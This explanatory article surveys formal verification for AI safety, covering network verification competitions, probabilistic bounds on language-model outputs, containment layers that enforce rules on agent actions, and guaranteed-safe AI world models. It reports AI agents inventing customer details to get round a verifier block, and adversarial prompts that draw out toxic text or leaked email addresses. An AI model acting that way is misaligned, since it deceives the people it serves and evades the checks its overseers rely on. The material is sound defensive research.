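The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved. The original verification runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

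The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow a change to only one pixel of one photograph. A change that small probably leaves most relus on one side of zero, so few need splitting. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were far harder for the winner to verify, partly because the benchmark's designers had removed every image that an older method could easily verify.

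One tool, ACT, reported that all 200 specifications for the transformers hold. That may be true, but the competition cannot confirm it. The designers had removed the images for which they found a counterexample, and the organisers penalise a false "holds" only if somebody produces a counterexample. A tool that always answered "holds" without checking could have got the same score.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. Some of these answers were faulty counterexamples, as with the tool that made the most errors. A verifier's verdict that a property holds is thus weaker evidence than a theorem in Lean, because it depends on a large program that may have bugs. To address this, Ladner and colleagues have the long-term goal of requiring verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

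### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify because of a step called attention. For each piece of text or image (a token), the network computes scores s₁, …, s_K for the K tokens it can draw on. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with a formula known as softmax:

weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

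An attention layer gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information from the tokens. Raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token, so bounds that treat the weights separately are too loose.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly: finding the lowest value the weighted average can take when each score is only known to lie within a range. The paper proves that this minimum can be reached with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K scores. The average is lowest when the smallest values get their highest scores and the largest values get their lowest scores. Once the values are sorted, the verifier only has to find where to switch from highest to lowest scores, so it needs to check just K + 1 combinations. For 128 tokens, that is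 129 combinations instead of about 3 × 10³⁸.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small transformers that read handwritten digits. On a network that only distinguishes 0 from 1, with ε = 0.03, it raised the share of correctly classified images that had a robustness proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also proved that no method can get a better bound from the ranges of the scores alone, so further progress has to use information about how the scores vary together.

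Language models are more than a million times larger than these networks, and their inputs are also harder to write specifications for. Words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, so somebody has to decide which texts count as close to each other. One benchmark in the competition tries to do this for a filter that detects certain requests to a chatbot, such as asking whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, and the specification requires a small classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those lists. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems and found that the specification fails in 662 of them. Some of the failures may be harmless, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

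*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes rigorous reasoning about general-purpose transformers as an open question. It connects them to weighted automata, a simpler kind of machine with an established theory, but its algorithm is a statistical test of whether two models behave alike.

Researchers have proved narrower results about full-sized language models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a single prompt passes a given check. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible responses form a tree. BEAVER explores the tree by always extending the most probable unfinished response, and it runs the check on each finished one.

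Suppose BEAVER has found finished responses that pass with a total probability of 70% and ones that fail with a total of 12%, leaving 18% unresolved. Then the probability of passing is between 70% and 88%. This bound is certain, unlike the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence. If the developer requires a 90% chance of passing, the prompt already fails that requirement.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied BEAVER to five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. To test for toxic language, they made 300 prompts by combining provocative texts with instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a non-toxic response was below 90%. BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and one safe for Llama-3.3-70B, and 54 risky and 142 safe for Qwen3-4B. Each prompt took about two minutes, and BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based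 on random sampling.

The method works on such large models because it runs the model many times and adds up probabilities instead of analysing the weights. It is close to exhaustive testing and, like it, scales poorly as the number of possibilities grows. The responses in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, or one or two sentences, and another trained network, which can be wrong, checked them for toxicity. Each bound also covers only one prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

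Wadhwa and colleagues use statistics to draw conclusions about many prompts. They tested whether five models reveal email addresses from a leaked collection, using prompts drawn at random from a large adversarial set. For each model, they are 95% confident that at least 42% of the prompts in that set each have more than a 10% chance of making the model reveal an address.

They also used BEAVER to examine models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In a programming test, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure. BEAVER proved that in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, a risk that someone who read only the reasoning would have missed.

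In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for rare harmful responses. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with harmful text, and use it to choose which parts of the tree of possible responses to explore. The result is valid even if this direction is a poor guide, because they add up only the true probabilities of harmful responses they have found. The sum is a lower bound on the chance of harm, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe.

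### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A proof about a network can be shorter if its author knows how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (the study of how a network's weights carry out a task). They chose a task simple enough to understand completely, and trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks get 99.92% of them right.

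Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks do it. The networks attend more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that receives the most attention. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

This explanation allows proofs that need much less computation. One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and uses a mathematical argument to extend the result to the rest. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies in all, which rely on the explanation to different degrees.

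| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement of the bounds | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, and only the accuracy that the proof can establish changes. The proof in the second row needs about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the operations further lowers that accuracy much more, and one of the strategies that needs little computation established an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

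The accuracy is lost because the explanation does not account for everything in the weights. The remainder looks like noise and has little effect when the network runs, but a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. The worst-case effect grows quickly as they pass through successive components. Gross and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to using the method. The problem already appears in a network with one layer and one known task, so it is likely to be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers and no complete explanation.

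These theorems also give a different guarantee from robustness proofs, which cover every input in a small region. A proof of 95% accuracy applies to all possible inputs taken together, so it doesn't identify which ones the network gets wrong, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation should lead to a shorter proof and a tighter bound. Grading explanations this way does not require a bound tight enough for a safety argument.

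### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every step, which can make a correct theorem false of the running program. Consider a network with one input x between 0.5 and 1 and the output

y = relu(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so y is always at least 0.5. But the common 32-bit floating-point format has no numbers between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The computer rounds the sum down to 16,777,216, so the output is 0 for every permitted input.

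The order in which numbers are added also affects the result. In the same format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then adding 1 again gives 16,777,216, while adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

The competition's organisers ran into this problem when judging counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a specification while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points but does not overrule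 another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the software that runs the network.

A verifier also rounds its calculations, so it might compute a bound of 0.9999999 when the true value is 1.0000001. Tools can guard against this by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, offers this kind of protection on an ordinary processor. Many experiments lack such protection. For instance, the guarantees in *Vertex-Softmax* hold for exact arithmetic, but most of its reported results come from standard floating-point software.

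A proof covers the running network as well only if its safety margin is larger than the total rounding error. That error depends on the number format, the chip and the order of the additions, so these belong in the trust bundle.

### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers argue that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. Their arguments usually start from Rice's theorem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of what programs do, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

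Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the reasoning with a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run, under the rule that a program must never open a safe. For any program M that has no access to the safe, one can build a new program that runs M and opens the safe when M finishes. The new program obeys the rule exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could judge every program could therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing's theorem rules out.

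Proving even one program safe can be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. One such problem is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could search for an exception and open the safe if it found one. A proof that this program never opens the safe would also prove the conjecture.

These results rule out any single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but they leave open proofs about particular programs. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but 2x = 7 clearly has none. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including the payment program from the first section, and the proof of that program's $1,000 cap is still valid.

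*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion than this allows, arguing that verifiably safe general AI is structurally impossible and that better engineering will not make it possible. Yet the paper accepts that a fixed system can be verified at one moment. Its main concern is systems that modify themselves, and it proves that no algorithm can decide for all such systems whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

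That conclusion does not follow, because the theorem again concerns a single procedure that must work for every system. The firm in the payment example could replace its AI model every week, or let the model rewrite itself, and the cap would hold as long as the payment program stayed the same. A system could also install only updates that come with a checked proof that the property survives, though it would have to reject some harmless updates that lack one. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably counts such restrictions as sacrifices, but many developers could accept them.

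Hasan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan proves that, when n is above a certain threshold, a formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and the complexity of x is greater than n", and infers that no verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity.

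The inference fails because the theorem is about the two claims together. The claim about complexity is known to be unprovable above some threshold, which is enough to make the combination unprovable. Compliance on its own may still be easy to prove. Suppose the policy is that a number must be even. A random even number with a billion digits has very high complexity, but anyone can prove that it complies by looking at its last digit.

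Pérez-Acle more carefully states that the theorems do not make gatekeeping hopeless. A gatekeeper need not judge every program correctly. A checkable list is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list will omit some safe programs, since any sound set of rules that takes n bits to write down omits a safe program of about n bits. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty typically comes from programs built to cause it. Random programs are very different from AI systems, so this is only weak evidence about AI.

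Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying most trained networks. A classifier performs a fixed number of operations and stops, and on a real computer it has a finite number of possible inputs. Someone with unlimited time could check them all, so the obstacle to verification is the amount of work required.

An AI agent is different because it can run indefinitely and store its results. If a user asks an agent to carry out the Goldbach search and open the safe when it finds an exception, the agent's safety depends on whether the conjecture is true. A time limit makes the question decidable again, but this may not help much in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running them up to the limit.

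### Designing networks for proof

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Max Tegmark, answers arguments from undecidability by saying that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. They can design a system and its proof together, and decline to build anything they cannot prove safe.

Engineers already produce verified software this way, and the payment program has a short proof because its design is simple. This approach is harder to apply to trained networks because nobody designs their weights. Training selects the weights for their performance on examples, and weights that perform well may be very hard to reason about.

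In certified training, developers reward a network for having good provable bounds as well as for correct answers. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that one of the competition's organisers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of images showing ten kinds of animals and vehicles. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and robust. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the proved share fell to 60.3%, partly because more than twice as many verification attempts ran out of time. Both networks were considerably less accurate than ordinarily trained ones, which score well over 90% on this task, even though the pictures are small and the proofs cover changes of only two steps in 255.

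Design works better for small controllers. In one of the competition's benchmarks, developers trained a second network, a safety certificate, alongside the network that controls a machine. The certificate marks out a set of states, and the verifier has to prove that every state in the set is safe and that the controller never takes the machine from a state inside the set to one outside. If both hold, a machine that starts inside the set stays safe forever. This is the same induction as in the payment proof, applied to the machine's states instead of the day's total. Three tools solved all 12 problems in the benchmark and proved six of the certificates correct. The machines are simple, with states described by two to six numbers.

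A theoretical result suggests that provable networks exist for much harder tasks. Networks can approximate any continuous function, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* reports that this remains true of networks that interval bounds can verify. So if a network is robust but interval bounds fail to prove it, there is another network that behaves almost identically and that they can prove robust. But the known construction probably grows exponentially with the size of the input space, which would make it useless for images, let alone text.

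For language models, Omohundro's reply remains a proposal. None of the competition's benchmarks is a large language model, and certified training needs an exact requirement, such as "class c keeps the highest score." There is no comparable formula for a harmless answer. Today, engineers can design for proof much more easily in the ordinary code around a language model than in its weights.

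## Proofs about the software that carries out a model's actions

The containment layer, the ordinary software that carries out a model's actions, often checks very little. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that in common benchmarks for customer-service agents, some tools execute any well-formed request. If an agent asks to cancel a non-refundable reservation, the tool cancels it. The company's policy exists only in a document that the model is told to follow, so it works only if the model applies it every time.

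Moon and Varshney propose putting the rule in the software and proving that the software enforces it, without proving anything about the model. They call this containment verification and compare it to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost, so that the safeguard does not depend on the control system working.

### A model that can return any action

The containment layer accepts a fixed list of kinds of action, which programmers call a type. The list might contain Wait, along with Read(f) and Delete(f) for any file f. A parser turns the model's text into one of these actions before the layer does anything with it.

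Moon and Varshney represent the model in Dafny as a function with no body. The proof can use only the fact that this function returns an action of the declared type, so it must work for every action of that type. As in the payment proof, the guarantee therefore holds whether the model's choices are sensible, mistaken or malicious, and it does not weaken when a developer installs a more capable model.

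### A rule about deleting files

Suppose a firm uses an agent to tidy a shared disk. The agent may delete only files in a folder called scratch, and at most three per session.

Each step of the containment layer has four parts: the state s before the step, the model's action a, the resulting event e (such as a deletion or "no effect") and the state s′ after the step. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true exactly when the step is permitted.

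The proof uses two descriptions of the layer. One of them, M, is short so that people can read it. Its state is n, the number of deletions so far, which starts at 0. If the model returns Delete(f) when f is in scratch and n < 3, M deletes f and adds 1 to n. Otherwise M has no effect and n stays the same.

I describes the actual program, which keeps a log of the name and time of each deletion instead of a counter. The program deletes f only if f is in scratch and the log has fewer than three entries. A state of M matches a state of I if n equals the number of entries in the log.

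Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem has four conditions:

1. Every step of M satisfies its policy Π_M, for every sequence of actions. In the example, M deletes a file only if it is in scratch and n < 3, so n never exceeds 3.
2. M and I start in matching states. Here, n is 0 and the log is empty.
3. Whenever M and I are in matching states and I takes a step, M can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the two end in matching states. If the program deletes a file, its checks have succeeded, so M deletes the file too, and n and the log both grow by one. If the program rejects the request, so does M.
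4. If M's step satisfies Π_M, the matching step of I satisfies its policy Π_I. Since n equals the length of the log, a limit of three on n is also a limit of three on the log.

Under these conditions, for every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … and every step i,

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The proof is by induction on the steps of any run of the program, whatever actions the model chose. The starting states match by condition 2. If the states match before step i, then by condition 3 M can take a step with the same action, after which the states match again. Repeating this gives a complete run of M that matches the program's run. Every step of M's run is safe by condition 1, so every step of the program's run is safe by condition 4.

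If the programmer had mistakenly allowed a deletion whenever the log had *at most* three entries, the program could delete a fourth file while M, with n = 3, could not. Condition 3 would then fail, and Dafny would reject the proof.

The theorem concerns events in the description I. Moon and Varshney extend it to the running system with a corollary: if every externally visible effect of the deployed software corresponds to an event in I, then every such effect satisfies Π_I. This condition is the effect exclusivity assumption from the first section, which fails if the agent can also delete files through a backup tool. Even when the assumption holds, the policy can fail to prevent harm. If the type included Write(f, text), the model could replace the payroll file with an empty one without deleting anything.

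### The PocketFlow proof

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines of code. A developer describes an agent as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as asking the model a question or reading a file. The framework's central loop runs a node, then follows the arrow labeled with the action that node returns to reach the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain contain a similar loop.

Moon and Varshney verified this loop for four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace folder, call only approved tools and take at most a fixed number of steps. In the theorem, the file rule means that the text of every path the agent reads starts with the workspace's path. On many systems, /work/../payroll starts with /work but leads out of that folder, so the rule confines reads to the workspace only if other software has already resolved such paths.

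Claude models wrote the formal parts. The model that wrote the safety requirement saw the list of actions and a template of common safety properties, but not PocketFlow's code. Later steps could use the code but could not weaken the requirement. Before the final verification, each result had to pass three automatic checks:

- Dafny can read the files and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
- Dafny rejects the proof after software has removed nearly everything from the invariant, the statement that the induction carries from one step to the next. If Dafny still accepted it, the theorem would have needed no real argument.
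- Dafny rejects the proof after a language model has inserted a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney tried this on two agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. All four runs passed every check, and Dafny verified each path through the graphs in at most 2.5 seconds. Hiding the code made little difference for the agent that reads files. The requirement written with the code visible contained a few details copied from the program but still excluded bad behaviour.

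The difference was serious for an agent that looks up documents. The template had a list for tool calls but none for documents. The model that could not see the code used the tool-call list to stand for documents, and required every document on it to be an approved one. The model that could see the code left the list empty because it did not fit this agent. An empty list automatically meets the requirement that every listed call be approved, so nothing limited which documents the agent could read. The automatic checks did not catch this because they tamper with the proof and do not test whether each part of the requirement applies to anything. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that each such list can contain something. Four runs are too few to show how often hiding the code helps.

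Dafny translates the verified code into Python, which is what actually runs. Moon and Varshney tested the Python version on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. They list what a user still has to trust:

- the policy itself
- the definitions that match states and events in the two descriptions
- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's text into an action and passes it to the verified loop
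- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The list does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts. The descriptions also leave out timing, concurrency and hardware, and a bug in Python or the operating system could invalidate the guarantee. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox.

### More tools and arbitrary commands

Useful agents need more than four kinds of action. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 customer-service tools with 45 rules written in Lean. One rule lets an agent exchange an order only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. The software that enforces the rules checks its own records for the confirmation and ignores any statement in the model's output that the customer agreed. Sankar and colleagues proved that this software allows a tool call exactly when the rules permit it. The guarantee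 assumes that the records are accurate and that every call that matters passes through the check. In tests with five models, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the software and none with it.

Programming agents are harder to contain because they usually need a shell, through which one line of text can delete, copy or upload almost anything. Moon and Varshney warn that if a containment layer offers a general shell, the layer's guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that shell.

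*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that observes what each command does before letting it take effect. The system runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates the operations it observes into 11 kinds of action, such as copy, delete and upload, and a Lean program compares these with the policy. If the policy permits them all, the system applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

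Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy for action sequences of any length. One is that no permitted sequence deletes a protected system file, apart from listed exceptions. They did not prove that the translation from observed operations to actions is correct, but tested it on randomly generated file operations with known effects. The translation is therefore part of the trusted base, along with the operating system's kernel and the software that traces commands. Among recorded runs in which the system could trace every action, it blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones.

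### What a check on actions can enforce

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) recounts Fred Schneider's classic result that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce exactly the safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that can only be broken at a definite moment, after which nothing can repair the violation. An example is "Never delete a file outside scratch."

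Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this to software that must approve or block an agent's action before an irreversible effect. Ray counts a rule as enforced if the software never lets a violation through and never interferes with a run that complies. A rule is enforceable in this sense if and only if

- it is a safety property, and
- the software can work out from the events so far whether a proposed action would break it.

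A daily cap on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, since the software needs only a running total for each recipient and a reliable clock. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. When the agent proposes a payment, a confirmation may still come, so blocking the payment could interfere with a run that complies. But if the software allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule, and the software could not have detected the violation at any point. A firm can avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation *before* the payment, which turns the rule into a safety property.

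Ray's third example is "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient". This is a safety property, and checking the recipient is easy. But deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgement, and the classifier or language model that decides will sometimes be wrong. A proof can therefore show only that the software blocks every flagged message to an unapproved recipient.

This difficulty is greater when the property to be proved is that a reply is true or that advice is good. Suppose the agent that tidies the disk can also return Reply(text). The proof assumes nothing about the text, so it holds whether the reply is true or false. It can guarantee limits on a reply's length or recipient, but it cannot show that "last night's backup finished" is true unless the containment layer checks that claim. A developer can add the check if the layer has a reliable record of backups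 and replies about them take a fixed form. No record can establish whether "you can safely delete the 2019 accounts" is sound advice, because that depends on tax law, the firm's plans and what else it has kept.

The experiments show the same limit. When Sankar and colleagues tested attacks whose harm lies in the agent's reply, the attacks succeeded in 41.0% of unguarded customer-service and travel runs and 30.2% of guarded ones. Sistla and colleagues found that 22% of runs on one programming benchmark and 28% on another required a person or another model to interpret content. An agent that makes a harmful change to a file it has permission to edit is still performing a permitted action.

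Many practical rules do fit the method. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that software could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with specific jobs. Simple checks were enough for 95% of those requirements. However, they chose benchmarks with explicit rules, and 85% of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed had no requirements precise enough to verify.

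### The verifier tax

A proof that an agent takes no forbidden action does not show that it finishes its work. Dantas and colleagues measure both with the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Their survey highlights a study of simulated customer service in which a verifier blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this gap the verifier tax and give the finding their lowest evidence grade because nobody has replicated the figures.

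The study is *The Verifier Tax* (2026) by Sah, Sah and colleagues, who use the term for the extra computing. Agents with planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as agents without them. The success rates were as follows:

| Model and task | Success without verifier | Of which safe | Success with verifier | Of which safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
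| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier did not lower it in any setting. These figures therefore do not support the summary in one of the survey's tables, which lists the finding as enforcement *reducing* the safe success rate. The study supports the conclusion that blocking bad actions does little to help an agent that cannot find a good one, since the agent failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions.

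Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate to agents inventing customer details to get round a block. The agents also did this when nothing blocked them. GPT-OSS-20B used invented details in 93.7% of all retail runs, with and without the verifier, so the verifier probably missed most of them. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a proved program. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, which happened in 28 runs. Sah and colleagues suggest using an ordinary check instead, which would reject any identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result. Both models tested were also small, and stronger ones may recover better.

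Studies with rule-based checks found a much smaller drop in task completion. Hong and colleagues report that such checks maintained or improved task completion, possibly because a clear rejection prompts the agent to try something else. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard. This fell to 68.9% when the guard told the agent only that its call had not gone through, and to 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The drop to 70.9% could easily be due to chance.

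Software can also propose a permitted action itself. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes a model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for a small change that would make a blocked call permissible, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. Lean found one, with a proof, for 88 of the 252 calls that the guard had blocked because of a wrong value. They ran the search afterwards, so they do not know whether it would have helped the agents finish more tasks.

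A policy that does not fit the work can still stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because many tasks required changes. Completion stayed at about 75% on the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

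## Proofs about effects on the physical world

A proof about a containment layer extends only as far as an event such as a deleted file or a payment. Some of the most feared harms from advanced AI, such as an engineered epidemic or a failed power grid, occur later, through the effects of such events on machines, bodies and societies. A proof about those effects needs a world model that describes them. Researchers published two ambitious plans for such proofs in 2023 and 2024, and a British government agency has since put £59 million into a programme based on similar ideas.

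### Machines that act only with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro want the provable contracts from the first section to govern every kind of dangerous equipment. A graphics processor (the kind of chip that runs most AI) would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance, and a drone would take off only with a proof that the flight is safe. Further contracts would limit how anyone can change these rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure.

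Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They want proofs to block this attack at every stage. The design software would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, the data centre would run only certified AI programs, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

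Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the AI systems in such a world to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They want AI to discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof. This is a long way off for language models. Researchers working on compact proofs could not fully account for the weights of even a one-layer network that picks the largest of four numbers.

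The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). The paper argues that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that a hostile AI will probably find any weakness that no proof rules out. But a proof shows that something is impossible only in the system as described. Omohundro has himself drawn attention to Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. Attackers can use it to steal cryptographic keys. A proof that assumes memory cells are independent would still be valid, but it wouldn't prevent this theft on a chip where the assumption is false.

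Omohundro has also argued from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property that really holds must have a proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Suppose a DNA sequence is harmless only because of an undiscovered feature of the immune system. The axioms then also allow bodies without this feature, some of which the sequence would harm, so no proof of safety exists until somebody discovers the feature and adds it to the axioms.

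### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The fullest account of this approach comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell, Seshia and Wing. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world
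- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate, allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. The specification should reflect the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation.

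The guarantee can be a probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example that can be written in words as

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

To evaluate whether the AI causes harm, one picks a possible outcome for everything unknown and runs the world model twice, once with the AI's actions and once without. The case counts as harm if a person is hurt in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of such cases must be below one in 10,000. Both runs depend on the world model, and so does the definition of "hurt", which somebody has to write in terms of the things the model describes.

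Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models from human experts | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | Standard tests |
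| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some concepts | Fuzzing based on outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from human-audited parts | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
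| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for safety in general | A search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | | | A search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

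Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough when there is a formal proof, since people need to understand only the program that checks the proof.

The $1,000 payment cap has a world model at level 5 because it holds for any sequence of events. This is possible because its specification covers only the payments that the program sends. A specification about harm to people could not hold in every possible world, since in some imaginable world every action would cause a disaster. Someone who wants a guarantee about harm therefore has to say which worlds are possible.

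Engineers already write such descriptions by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program for experts to audit. They doubt that anyone can predict human behaviour both accurately and in a form people can understand. A world model can instead list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier can check that the specification holds for all of them. The model can also mix levels of precision, for instance by describing a system's sensors exactly and its users more loosely.

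### A DNA synthesis machine

Laboratories use DNA synthesis machines to make molecules from a sequence typed into a computer. Dalrymple and colleagues briefly outline how to make this safe. Their specification is to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen or toxic substance, and to accept those that benefit human health. Their world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". An AI system would have to verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a conservative limit.

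Those few words about the world model cover a great deal. To show that no product of the machine will cause an epidemic, it would have to describe:

- how the machine turns a sequence into a molecule, how often it makes mistakes, and how somebody might tamper with it
- what customers could build by joining several products together, since scientists have already made an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic fragments
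- what the DNA does in a living thing, whether as the genome of a virus or as an insertion into human cells
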